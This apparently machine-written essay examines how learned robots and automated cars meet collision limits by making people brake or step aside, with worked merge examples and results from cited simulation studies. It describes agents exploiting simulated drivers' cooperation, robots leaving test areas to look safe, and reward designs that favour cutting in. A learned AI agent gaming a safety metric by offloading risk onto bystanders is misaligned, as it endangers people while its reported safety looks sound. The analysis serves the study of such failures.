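# Learned agents that stay safe by making people get out of the way

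## Collision costs and the people who prevent the collision

Many engineers now train mobile robots and automated cars by trial and error in simulation to reach a destination without hitting anyone. The usual measures of success include how often the machine arrives and how often it collides. But either the machine or the person can prevent a collision, and the collision count doesn't show whether the machine gave way to people or people gave way to it.

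*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car that has to change lanes before a junction, beside a slow and nearly solid queue. The cars were four metres long and the initial gaps were half a metre to three metres, so at the start no gap could hold a car. The learning car got in by repeatedly probing the target lane until a space opened, and it succeeded in 80 to 90.5 per cent of runs, depending on the other drivers. The queue moved at only 2 to 5 metres per second, and a merge of this kind is rougher on the driver behind in faster traffic. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) describes a simulated car whose cruise controller can never run into the vehicle ahead, but which can still cut in front of a fast-moving car and make other drivers brake abruptly.

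In the other standard case, a robot walks straight at a crowd and the crowd parts. In *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) worried that a robot in training might learn to make everyone yield and collect a high reward for it, so they set up their simulator to prevent this. They did not measure how often it would happen otherwise.

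Nobody gets hurt in either case, but someone other than the agent does the avoiding. Three terms help describe this. Yielding is braking, waiting, swerving or stepping aside to let the agent through. The burden is what the person who yields has to do or put up with: the braking itself, a detour, a delay, alarm or lost options. Offloading is when the agent meets a safety requirement because other people take avoiding action in its place.

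Some reliance on other people yielding is normal. Saxena and colleagues point out that human drivers get through dense traffic because other drivers make room. A planner that expects nobody to make room may have no collision-free option except to stay still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A blanket ban on making people yield would therefore resolve little. The difficulty is telling whether a low collision count means that the agent is safe or that the people around it are careful.

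### Learning by trial, with people as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring what happens. The state is the information the agent acts on. For the robot in Liu and colleagues' simulator, the state holds its own position, velocity, goal, maximum speed, heading and size, and each person's position. The action is a velocity, which the robot picks at every time step. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, in this case a neural network that gives a probability to each possible velocity. After every action the simulator returns a single number called the reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a run, usually counting later rewards a little less.

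Liu and colleagues trained their network for ten million time steps, using twelve parallel copies of the simulator. The learning algorithm uses these runs to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than the network had predicted, and less likely if they led to less.

A model-free robot neither starts with a model of how people move nor learns one. It only experiences which states tend to follow its actions. The chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s is the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which the robot does not know. P covers how people respond to the robot as well as the geometry of the room. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) states this outright. Its robot can beep at pedestrians to clear a path, and the paper treats the whole crowd as one agent with a fixed and unknown policy, "modeled as a part of the environment". This kind of learner treats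 a person who steps aside like an automatic door, because the mathematics does not represent the person's effort.

There are decent reasons to have the car learn by trial and error. Saxena and colleagues argue that an automated car cannot reliably predict how other drivers will behave, and that modelling its interactions with several vehicles at every time step could be computationally intractable even with a reasonable model. Learning by trial and error avoids both problems, but it also means the car learns to use other drivers' cooperation without representing it as cooperation.

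### Penalties and constraints

Designers usually encode safety in one of two ways. The simpler is to give the agent a negative reward whenever it touches someone. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), whose simulator became the basis for much later work on crowds, gives the robot 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller deduction for passing within 0.2 metres of a person. Liu and colleagues use 10 and −20, and also reward each bit of progress towards the goal. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach, giving 1 for the goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle.

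An agent trained with a collision penalty will still risk a collision when the expected return is high enough. Chen and colleagues use a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.25 for a collision. Suppose an agent can only make a risky dash or stand still forever, which earns 0. Ignoring discounting and the deduction for near misses, a dash that ends in a collision with probability p is worth (1 − p) − 0.25p, which stays above zero until p reaches 0.8. A real policy nearly always has better alternatives than these, and Chen and colleagues' best one had a collision rate of zero, to two decimals, over 500 test runs. But the ratio of the reward to the penalty determines how much risk is worth taking, and designers tend to set that ratio by hand.

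The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same complaint with a penalty of −100: the agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale wrong. The remedy it describes is a constraint, a ceiling on the expected total of some cost, which the designer keeps separate from the reward. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. In the notation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lightly simplified, the problem is to choose the policy π that solves

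maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ κ

where r is the reward and c the cost at each time step t, the sums run over a whole episode, E is the average over episodes under π, and κ is the limit. Suppose that c is 1 when the agent touches a person and 0 otherwise, and that the episode ends at the first touch. The expected total cost is then simply the probability of a collision, and κ = 0.01 allows one collision in a hundred runs on average. High reward elsewhere cannot buy a policy out of the limit, as it can with a penalty. The limit does hold only on average, and a policy that satisfies it may still hit someone in a particular run.

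In practice the two approaches are closely related. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a common way to solve the constrained problem, which is to train on the penalised reward r − λc and adjust λ during training. λ goes up when the measured cost is above the limit and down when it is below. The survey interprets λ as the price of violating the constraint. The designer chooses a tolerable collision rate, and the algorithm finds the λ that achieves it.

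This improves how the designer states the requirement, but c still measures only contact. If the driver behind the merging car brakes hard and stops thirty centimetres short, c is 0, just as it would be if the merging car had waited for a proper gap. Lowering the ceiling does not make the two merges count differently. The reward may not help either. Saxena and colleagues' reward has terms for the learning car's speed, its position and heading in the lane, its jerk, its steering rate and the distance left before the lane ends. It penalises jerk and fast steering for the comfort of the learning car's passengers, but it has no term for the comfort of the driver who braked.

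The cost can be based on distance instead of contact. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a crowd robot as a constrained Markov decision process that limits intrusions, measured as how far the robot enters a zone around each person's current and predicted next positions. It constrains intrusions because collisions are rare and so give the learner little information. In the main test, the robot collided in 2.93 per cent of runs, against 13.81 per cent for CrowdNav++, an earlier learned system, but took about two and a half seconds longer to arrive. An intrusion cost includes close passes that a collision cost leaves out, which is a step towards measuring the burden on pedestrians. But it measures only distance, so it does not count the effort of a pedestrian who keeps that distance large by jumping back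 early.

### Simulated people who react, and simulated people who do not

The agent learns about people from simulated ones, so what it learns depends heavily on how they behave. Reactive people change course because of the agent, while non-reactive people move as if it were not there. Papers on crowd navigation tend to call the robot "visible" when the simulated people are reactive and "invisible" when they are not.

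Driving simulators often mix drivers who yield with drivers who don't. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) places drivers on a continuous scale from yielding to the merging car to ignoring it. In Saxena and colleagues' simulator, each driver's cooperativeness, between 0 and 1, is the probability in each fifth of a second that the driver slows down for a car that has come into view at the side. According to a footnote, every driver always yields to a vehicle directly in front. In traffic without random stopping and starting, the learning car succeeded in 90 per cent of runs among cooperative drivers and 87 per cent among aggressive ones, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that the mix of drivers does not affect their approach. They may be right, but even the most aggressive drivers brake once the car is directly in front of them, so a policy that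 relied on this braking would produce much the same results.

Most of the crowd simulators discussed here move pedestrians using a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. At each time step, a walker checks whether its current velocity and each neighbour's would make the two collide within the next few seconds. If so, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision and makes half of that change, on the assumption that the neighbour will make the other half. It then takes the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that satisfies this condition for all its neighbours at once.

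The arrangement works well when everyone follows it. If one party does nothing, the other still makes only its half of the correction at each step, so the full correction may come too late. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the method's known weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues used ORCA to steer the robot as well as the people, and ran 500 test cases with reactive people and 500 with non-reactive people. The robot's collision rate was zero with reactive people, by design according to a note in the results table, and 57 per cent with non-reactive people. ORCA involves no training, so the difference did not come from learning. In the reactive tests, the robot did have the advantage of an extra 0.1 metres of virtual radius to keep it at a comfortable distance, which makes the comparison slightly less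 direct. The best learned policy in the same paper had a collision rate of zero in both settings. The collision rates from the reactive tests alone would therefore not distinguish the two planners, even though ORCA relied on the crowd to do half of the avoiding.

The 57 per cent figure measures how far the zero collision rate depended on people looking where they were going. It does not predict what would happen in a station concourse, where people do look.

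Many designers of crowd robots have responded by hiding the robot from the simulated people during training. Liu and colleagues did this in both of the papers above, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) does the same, to stop the robot from learning to force people to yield. Li and Garcke (2026) hide the robot for the same reason in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*. They also found another way that a collision count can make a robot look better than it is. The CrowdNav++ benchmark they used had no walls, and in 16 to 32 per cent of successful runs, depending on the method, the robot had left the test area, where it could go round the crowd. Li and Garcke added walls and counted touching them as a collision.

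Van Der Meer and colleagues hide the robot from the simulated pedestrians in training, so that the policy has to learn to avoid them without their help. They make the robot visible in testing because real people would see it. This is sensible, but it means the test collision rates reflect any help the simulated pedestrians gave in avoiding collisions.

The first limitation Liu and colleagues list in their 2020 paper is that hiding the robot from simulated pedestrians is unrealistic, because real pedestrians and robots affect each other's movements. A robot that has no effect on anyone in the simulation cannot learn to push people aside, but it is also difficult to judge how considerate it is, since no one ever has to brake, wait or walk round it.

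## How a collision limit comes to be met by other people's effort

A crowd robot has to do all the avoiding itself if it trains among simulated pedestrians who cannot see it. Automated cars more often train among simulated drivers who react to them, so they can learn to leave much of the avoiding to those drivers and still meet a strict limit on collisions.

### Conflicts, and failures to resolve them

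Suppose an agent does something that will end in a collision unless the other person brakes, swerves or steps aside. Call that a conflict. For a collision to follow, the other person also has to fail to resolve it, so

P(collision) = q × f

where q is the probability that the agent creates a conflict in a given encounter, and f is the probability that the other person then fails to resolve it. The formula leaves out crashes that the other person causes.

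A collision limit restricts only the product of two rates: how often a car creates a conflict, and how often the other driver fails to prevent the collision. Suppose a patient car and a pushy car each merge 10,000 times. The patient car creates a conflict in ten merges, among drivers so inattentive that one in ten fails to brake. The pushy car creates a conflict in every merge, among drivers so alert that only one in 10,000 fails to brake. Each car would average one collision, but about nine drivers would have to brake for the patient car and about 9,999 for the pushy one.

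The product is a simplification, though some simulation results fit it well. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by self-play, in which copies of a single policy drive all the vehicles and learn from meeting one another. Each car drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for its collision penalty. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one of these careless cars was involved in 49 per cent of collisions, though by chance only 19 per cent of pairs would include one. If the 49 per cent includes the 8, pairs with one careless car collide about 3.6 times as often as pairs with none, and pairs with two collide about 13 times as often, which is roughly 3.6 times 3.6. Careful drivers prevented many, but not all, of the collisions that careless ones would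 have caused.

Training can reduce collisions by lowering either q, how often the agent forces another driver to react, or f, how often that driver fails to avoid a crash. To lower q, the agent has to wait for a bigger gap, slow down or give up the merge, which usually takes longer. It can lower f by indicating early, which is good driving, or by cutting in on the drivers most likely to give way, which is less considerate. f is already low because people work hard not to crash, and the agent benefits from that effort without giving anything up.

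### One merge, worked through

A driver is travelling along a motorway at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres an hour. An automated car enters the driver's lane 18 metres ahead at 20 metres per second and holds that speed. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so if the driver does nothing, the cars collide after 18 / 8 = 2.25 seconds.

If the driver takes one second to react, 10 metres remain in which to slow by 8 metres per second. That requires braking at 8² / (2 × 10) = 3.2 m/s² for two and a half seconds, and the bumpers end up almost touching. Stopping the approach with five metres to spare requires 6.4 m/s². Sisask and colleagues penalise their own simulated cars for discomfort above 3 m/s².

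A driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds has six metres left and must brake at 5.3 m/s². After two seconds, only two metres remain, and the required 16 m/s² is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The merging car makes the same move in each case, so whether it leads to a collision depends on whether the driver behind was paying attention.

Suppose the agent loses 8 points for the time spent waiting for the next gap and 1,000 points for a collision. If it forces the merge, its expected loss from a collision is 1,000 × f points. Forcing the merge therefore loses fewer points on average than waiting whenever 1,000 × f is less than 8, meaning that the driver behind fails to brake in fewer than 0.8 per cent of cases.

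If a limit of one collision per 1,000 merges replaces the penalty, a car can force every merge and still meet the limit as long as f is below 0.1 per cent. If f is higher, the car can still force some merges and wait in the rest, because the limit applies to the average. The table shows the result for several failure rates, assuming collisions carry no separate penalty.

| How often the driver behind fails to brake | Expected collision cost of forcing | Cheaper choice under the penalty | Share of merges the car may force under the limit |
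|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 points | wait | 5% |
| 0.4% | 4 points | force | 25% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 points | force | 100% |
| never | 0 points | force | 100% |

The driver's braking adds nothing to the agent's cost, whether an alert driver brakes at 3.2 m/s² or a slower one has to brake at 5.3 m/s². If the merging car accelerated at 1 m/s² from the moment it entered the lane, the alert driver would need to brake at only about 1.3 m/s². But if the driver always brakes, accelerating prevents no collisions, so the agent gains nothing from it unless the reward includes something else, such as speed. The designer has to penalize the braking separately for the agent to take it into account.

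A designer might instead raise the collision penalty. The agent forces a merge when the chance that the other driver fails to brake is below a threshold, which equals the reward lost by waiting divided by the penalty. A penalty of 10,000 lowers this threshold from 0.8 to 0.08 per cent, and 100,000 lowers it to 0.008 per cent. If drivers fail to brake in 0.05 per cent of cases, the agent still forces the merge at 10,000 but waits at 100,000. A large penalty can therefore work when drivers do sometimes fail to brake, although it may also make the car refuse merges that most people would consider safe.

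But if the driver always brakes, f is zero, so f times the collision penalty is also zero. Forcing the merge then saves 8 points whether the collision penalty is a thousand points or a billion.

A limit on collisions does no better here. If other drivers always brake, a car can force every merge without a collision, so training lowers λ, the penalty on collisions, towards zero.

### Why training makes this worse

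In simulation, f depends on how the designer programmed the other drivers. Most driving benchmarks use the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which sets a car's acceleration by the formula

acceleration = a [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)² ]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would like to drive at, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the gap it wants. The constant a is its maximum acceleration, and δ controls how acceleration tapers off near v₀. The desired gap s\* grows with the car's speed and with how quickly it is catching up.

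Suppose the car behind the merging car in the example is driven by the IDM with fairly typical settings (a standstill gap of 2 metres, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s²). Its desired gap is 123 metres, but the actual gap is 18 metres, so it brakes at about 47 m/s², nearly five times the acceleration of gravity. A simulator can cap the braking at a realistic level, but the basic formula still includes no reaction time or lapses of attention.

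If the cap is 8 m/s², the simulated driver, who starts braking at once, can lose the excess 8 metres per second in 4 metres. A person with the same brakes and a one-second reaction time needs 12 metres. A learning car could therefore learn to treat any gap longer than about 4 metres as safe. In gaps between 4 and 12 metres, a human driver with that reaction time would hit the car every time, even though no collision would ever occur in simulation.

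*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes IDM traffic as predictable, cooperative and uniform, and warns that policies trained in it can learn to exploit its particular dynamics. But IDM cars don't always cooperate, because they respond to the vehicle in front, not to one waiting at the side. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which replaces them with a learned traffic model, describes a junction where the IDM car coming from the right always takes priority and never interacts with the tested car. A learning car in such traffic gains little by waiting to be let in, but once it enters the lane, the car behind brakes.

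Even if simulated drivers sometimes fail to avoid a collision, the training data may contain few examples. Suppose they fail in 1 per cent of forced merges. Forcing then loses 10 points on average and waiting loses 8, so the car should wait. But a batch of training data with 50 forced merges has a 60 per cent chance of containing no collisions. In such a batch, forcing looks 8 points better than waiting, so the update makes forcing more likely. A batch with a collision produces a large update in the other direction, and over enough batches the average comes out right. However, merges vary a great deal, and the car may encounter a particular combination, such as a lorry behind on a wet road with a distracted driver, only a handful of times. That may be too few for the updates to average out.

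The same problem affects the collision limit. If drivers fail to avoid a collision in 0.2 per cent of forced merges, a car that forces every merge collides at twice the limit of one in 1,000 merges. Yet it has about a one in seven chance of forcing 1,000 merges without a collision. More simulation fixes this kind of error, but it does not help if the simulated drivers never fail, because the learner then accurately estimates the wrong failure rate.

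The car can come to rely on other drivers braking without intending to make them brake. Many policies are trained alongside a second network, called a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come from each state. If the driver behind always brakes during training, being 18 metres ahead of a car that is closing at 8 metres per second ends well, and so does having an empty lane. The critic therefore learns to predict about the same reward for both situations, and neither network has to predict that the driver will brake.

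### Planners that predict the other driver's reaction

Some planners explicitly model how the other driver will react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built one that treats the human driver as someone pursuing their own goals. They estimated those goals by inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. The planner predicts how the driver would respond to each plan it considers, then chooses the plan with the best result for the automated car.

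The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down. It also blocked two lanes to make the person move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody programmed these tactics by hand. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that anticipates the driver's braking merges ahead.

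Sadigh and colleagues had some reason to present this as an improvement, since planners that only predicted where people would go and kept out of the way tended to be defensive and hard for other drivers to read. The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. Saxena and colleagues' car, which had no model of other drivers, learned to probe for a space in much the same way.

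In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), including Anca Dragan, who had also worked on the 2016 planner, observed that planners which account for human reactions were starting to cut people off. In their simulations, a car that considered only its own costs merged into a small gap and the human driver braked. They argue that the better a planner optimises, the more it matters that its cost function describes what designers actually want. The same holds for reinforcement learning, where a poor learner may never discover that it can force its way in, but a good one will if the reward favours doing so.

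An explicit model at least lets an engineer see the planner's assumptions. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that estimates the probability that the driver behind will yield, then uses it to choose which driver model to plan with. Li and colleagues fitted the driver models to 115 recorded merges in which the merging car got in ahead and 75 in which it had to fall in behind. The planner re-estimates the probability at every step, and the paper reports that it completed its lane changes without collisions.

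Two of the planner's settings show how an apparently strict design can still favour forcing other drivers to yield. When the estimated probability that a driver will yield is above 0.85, the planner treats yielding as certain and ignores the remaining doubt of up to 15 per cent until the next estimate. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000,000, but each time step in the wrong lane adds a penalty of 10,000, so, ignoring discounting, saving one time step justifies up to a 1 per cent chance of a collision. These settings evidently worked well enough in the tests.

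### What recent driving policies show

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 give indirect evidence that learned driving policies rely on the cooperation of simulated traffic. None of those discussed here measures how often or how hard a trained car makes other drivers brake, and none shows that a policy learned to cut in because simulated drivers brake.

Sisask and colleagues list "relying too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles" among the failures of their self-play policies. They ran 63 test scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario.

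This is a perfect result by the collision count. The two cars are copies of the same policy, so they can settle who goes first by any convention that works between them. A human on the main road expects the other car to wait and may be slower to brake, so f could be much higher on a real street.

The researchers also tested the policy with IDM drivers in all the other cars and examined 56 failures. In about six of them (11 per cent), the learned car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. These were conflicts that the other driver failed to resolve. Estimating the burden on other drivers would also require the number of similar moves that ended with the other driver braking in time, which this figure does not include.

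The policy may yield more readily to road users who will not yield to it. In training, the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted to cars. In tests with a pedestrian already on a crosswalk, the car yielded in 85 per cent of cases, usually by passing behind them. In the stop-line tests, the side-road car yielded to the main-road car in 41 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough, since passing behind a pedestrian delays a car very little and yielding at a junction may delay it more.

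Another approach is to test a trained policy among drivers who do not react. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a car by self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The car collided in 1.0 per cent of tests among copies of itself and in 2.7 per cent among replayed recordings of human drivers, which cannot brake for it. According to the paper, the car may drive aggressively and thread through narrow gaps.

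Losing cooperative partners probably explains only part of the increase, because replayed cars sometimes drive into the tested car from behind whatever it does. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained a version to stay close to 30 minutes of recorded human driving, and in their illustration this kind of policy waits for others to pass. Its collision rate still rose from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent, a much larger proportional increase than the aggressive policy's. The aggressive policy did cause more collisions itself, at a rate of 2.1 per cent against 0.7.

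In Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark, the self-play policy's lower score in replayed traffic does not by itself show that it had come to depend on others yielding, because replayed traffic was also harder for a planner that had not learned to exploit anyone. On the more interactive scenarios, the policy scored 59.5 among self-play traffic and 38.8 among replayed recordings, a fall of about 35 per cent. The researchers conclude that such policies overfit to the traffic they trained with. The other planner, which follows the IDM rules, fell from 20.5 to 12.1 between the same two settings, or about 41 per cent.

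Some evidence suggests that a policy trained among cars that brake for it may not depend on their braking. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a team at the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes a policy trained mainly among cars that follow an approximation of IDM. On nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, the policy scored higher than the recorded human drives on all three test sets, whether or not the other traffic reacted. A policy that avoided collisions only because others braked should have done badly when traffic did not react. However, Distelzweig and colleagues found that simple lane following with collision checks does well on one of these test sets, so a high score there may require little negotiation with other drivers.

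The Xiaomi team considers IDM traffic inadequate for real-world deployment and uses self-play instead, arguing that rule-based and replayed traffic does not respond as real drivers do. Self-play helped only slightly on nuPlan. The team attributes this to the benchmark's own use of IDM cars, which means that more natural interaction is not rewarded.

Self-play policies can also be too timid, and efforts to correct this show how a collision check can favour pushing in. In *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the starting policy ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of the more interactive tests, often because it kept yielding or hesitated too long. Switching the same network to its aggressive setting raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9. The rate of collisions that it caused rose only from 3.75 to 4.38 per cent, which offset little of the gain from waiting less.

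Wei and colleagues then went back to a point before each failure and let the car retry in styles from cautious to aggressive. They kept a retry only if the car reached its goal and no other vehicle had a new or earlier collision or left the road. Among these, they preferred retries with the fewest crashes or road departures by other vehicles, and then those with the earliest arrival. If two retries have equally many crashes and one arrives half a second sooner because a nearby vehicle braked hard, that one ranks higher.

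The policy trained on these retries completed more tasks than the starting policy and caused fewer collisions. At the normal setting, its collision rate was 2.57 per cent, against 3.75 per cent for the starting policy. Some of the improvement may come from using gaps that were safe all along, and some from other drivers braking more. The simulator computes every vehicle's speed at every step, so the two could be told apart, but Wei and colleagues leave measuring the effect on surrounding vehicles to future work.

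## Choosing how the simulated people react

In simulation, the designer sets f, the chance that other people fail to prevent a collision, by choosing how the simulated people react. If they always get out of the way, f is close to zero and a robot can walk straight at them. If they never react, f is 1 and every conflict ends in a collision. Robots trained with the same reward and collision limit can therefore behave very differently.

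### Why designers hide the robot

CrowdNav, the simulator that Chen and colleagues built, represents a robot and pedestrians as discs moving on a plane. The designer can make the robot visible or invisible to the pedestrians. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used the invisible setting to test how well the robot anticipated people's movements when it could not influence them. They called this setting a "clean testbed" but considered the visible one more realistic.

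In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained with the same option to stop the robot from learning to make everyone yield. In 2022, Liu and colleagues gave the same reason for using it with crowds of up to 20 people.

Their 2020 reward shows why they were worried. It gave the robot 10 points for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and 2 for each metre of progress. If everyone steps aside, a robot that heads straight at people earns all the progress points, avoids the collision penalty and arrives sooner than one that goes around them. The reward also deducted a little for coming within 0.25 metres of someone, but this has little effect if people move away before the robot gets that close. The 2022 reward added a penalty for entering people's predicted paths, but the robot was still invisible to the simulated people.

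### Training in one crowd and testing in the other

In 2025, Yao and colleagues tested whether hiding the robot from the simulated people makes a difference. They trained some policies in a crowd that avoided the robot and others in a crowd that ignored it. Each crowd had 20 people who moved around a 12-metre square and often changed destination. The robot had 50 seconds to reach its goal.

The researchers trained three policies in each crowd, with different random seeds, and tested all six in both crowds. They ran five sets of 250 runs for each policy in each crowd, so each collision rate in the table comes from 3,750 runs.

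| Crowd in training | Collisions when people react | Collisions when people do not react | Conflicts resolved by people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.93% | 49.52% | 98% |
| Non-reactive | 0.08% | 2.93% | 97% |

The policies trained in the reactive crowd looked safe when people reacted, colliding in fewer than one run in a hundred, but they collided in half of all runs when people stopped reacting.

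The last column estimates f from the formula P(collision) = q × f. When nobody reacts, f is 1, so the collision rate equals q, the rate at which the robot creates conflicts. Dividing the collision rate with reactive people by the collision rate with non-reactive people therefore gives f. This is approximate, because people who react also change which situations the robot gets into. On this estimate, people were about equally good at preventing collisions with either kind of robot, but the robots trained in the reactive crowd created about 17 times as many conflicts.

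So a robot trained in the reactive crowd probably needed someone to move in roughly half of its runs. In some of those runs, more than one person may have had to move, because a run without reactions ends at the first collision and any later conflicts aren't counted. The cross-test recorded only successes and collisions, so it does not show how much effort moving took. Someone who shifts half a step counts the same as someone who jumps back.

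All six policies also trained under the limit on intrusions. The limit did not prevent the dependence, probably because reactive people moved away, which kept the robot out of the zones around them.

### Why the invisible robots did better among people who react

The 0.08 per cent is surprising, as Yao and colleagues remark. A policy usually does best in the conditions it trained in, yet the robots trained without reactive people collided with such people less often than the robots trained with them.

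Part of the difference could be chance. The 0.08 per cent amounts to three collisions, and the reported spread implies that a single policy had all three. The 0.93 per cent amounts to about 35 collisions, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points between policies. Three policies on each side are too few to establish a gap of 0.85 points. The gap between 49.52 and 2.93 per cent is far too large to explain by chance, since the policies within each group differed by only about half a point.

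If the difference is real, one likely reason is that the robot and the people are now avoiding each other. A robot that has learned to do all the avoiding keeps doing so when people start to help. Some of the collisions in its 2.93 per cent collision rate probably happened when people walked into it and it had nowhere to go, and people who can see the robot don't walk into it.

The invisible robots also had more instructive practice, because every conflict with a crowd that ignored them ended in a collision and a penalty. By the estimate above, only about one conflict in 50 did in the reactive crowd, so a robot there could create many conflicts before the penalties added up to much.

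A third possibility is that the robots trained in the reactive crowd learned exactly what the reward favoured. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) helps to check this by testing several versions of Yao and colleagues' method in a non-reactive crowd. A version labelled "Naive" collided in 40.48 per cent of runs and took 11.6 seconds to cover 11.6 metres. Another, labelled "Cons.", collided in 2.80 per cent and took 16.6 seconds to cover 16.5 metres. These collision rates resemble those of the policies trained in the reactive and non-reactive crowds respectively, so the labels probably mark the same difference in training. Both versions moved at about one metre per second, and "Naive" saved five seconds by taking a straighter route.

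Suppose a reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each quarter-second step. The 10 points for reaching the goal are then worth about 1.1 points more if the robot arrives after 11.6 seconds instead of 16.6. A collision loses the robot roughly 30 points, counting the lost goal reward, so a collision rate of 0.93 per cent lowers the average reward by about 0.3 points per run. Leaving aside the limit on intrusions, the straighter route therefore gives a higher average reward, and a robot that takes it despite a few collisions has learned its task correctly.

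The invisible robots may also have met fewer people. In one illustrated run, Yao and colleagues' robot left the crowd at the start, while the earlier CrowdNav++ system headed for the goal until people surrounded it. A robot that goes around the crowd will rarely hit anyone, whether or not people react to it. Li and Garcke found that robots often left the test area in a closely related simulator without walls, so this explanation is worth checking against records of the robots' routes. The collision rates alone cannot distinguish it from the other explanations.

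### When reactive people did not spoil the training

Training with reactive people does not always make a robot depend on their reactions. In *COLSON*, Matsumoto, Tomita and colleagues (2025) trained robots in CrowdNav using nine methods, always with five pedestrians who reacted to the robot. They then tested each method with reactive and non-reactive pedestrians, using five training runs and 500 test episodes.

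Six of the nine methods did badly when people did not react, with collision rates rising from between 12 and 35 per cent to between 58 and 95 per cent. The other three collided in less than 2 per cent of runs with reactive people and at most 2.4 per cent with non-reactive ones. The best, QSM-A, went from 0.84 to 0.60 per cent, so it showed no sign of relying on people to react.

QSM-A uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. This lets it represent several different good moves, such as passing on the left or on the right. But one of the six methods that did badly also uses a diffusion policy, so the policy type alone does not explain the result.

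The size of the crowd may matter more. With five people to avoid, QSM-A took 9.24 seconds to reach its goal when people reacted and 9.37 seconds when they did not, so a competent robot gains very little by pushing through. In the crowd of 20, the straighter route saved about five seconds. Offloading is therefore likely to be more common where detours are long, and a test in a sparse crowd may not reveal it.

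In the same paper, a robot collided in 9.2 per cent of runs with reactive people and 81 per cent of runs with non-reactive people. This robot followed ORCA and had no training, so the 81 per cent is not evidence of learned dependence. The pedestrians in that test followed the social force model, which moves people as if their goals attracted them and other people repelled them. When the pedestrians also followed ORCA, the robot's collision rates were 0 and 56.8 per cent, much as Chen and colleagues had found.

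### What people who never react fail to teach

Making the robot invisible to simulated pedestrians removes the reward for pushing through, but it also makes some good behaviour useless. For example, a real pedestrian can take a robot's slowing down as an offer to go first, which is impossible if they cannot see it. Even standing still is dangerous, because a pedestrian may walk into the robot.

A robot trained among simulated people who never react to it may keep dodging when a person would prefer it to stop, or take a long detour when both could adjust slightly. It may also freeze in a very dense crowd. Li and Garcke, who hide the robot from their simulated people, acknowledge that people who never react do not fully capture real interaction.

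Hiding the robot also keeps a policy from relying on people's reactions, but the policy can still depend on other assumptions, such as how fast people walk. Yao and colleagues tested their invisible robots in three unfamiliar crowds. When a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, the collision rate rose from 2.93 to 12.75 per cent. When people walked in tight groups, it was 5.71 per cent. When they followed the social force model instead of ORCA, it fell to 1.04 per cent, which fits the researchers' observation that ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another.

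### Replaying recorded people

A designer can replay recordings of real pedestrians instead of writing rules for them. The speeds, hesitations and crossings are then real, but the pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does.

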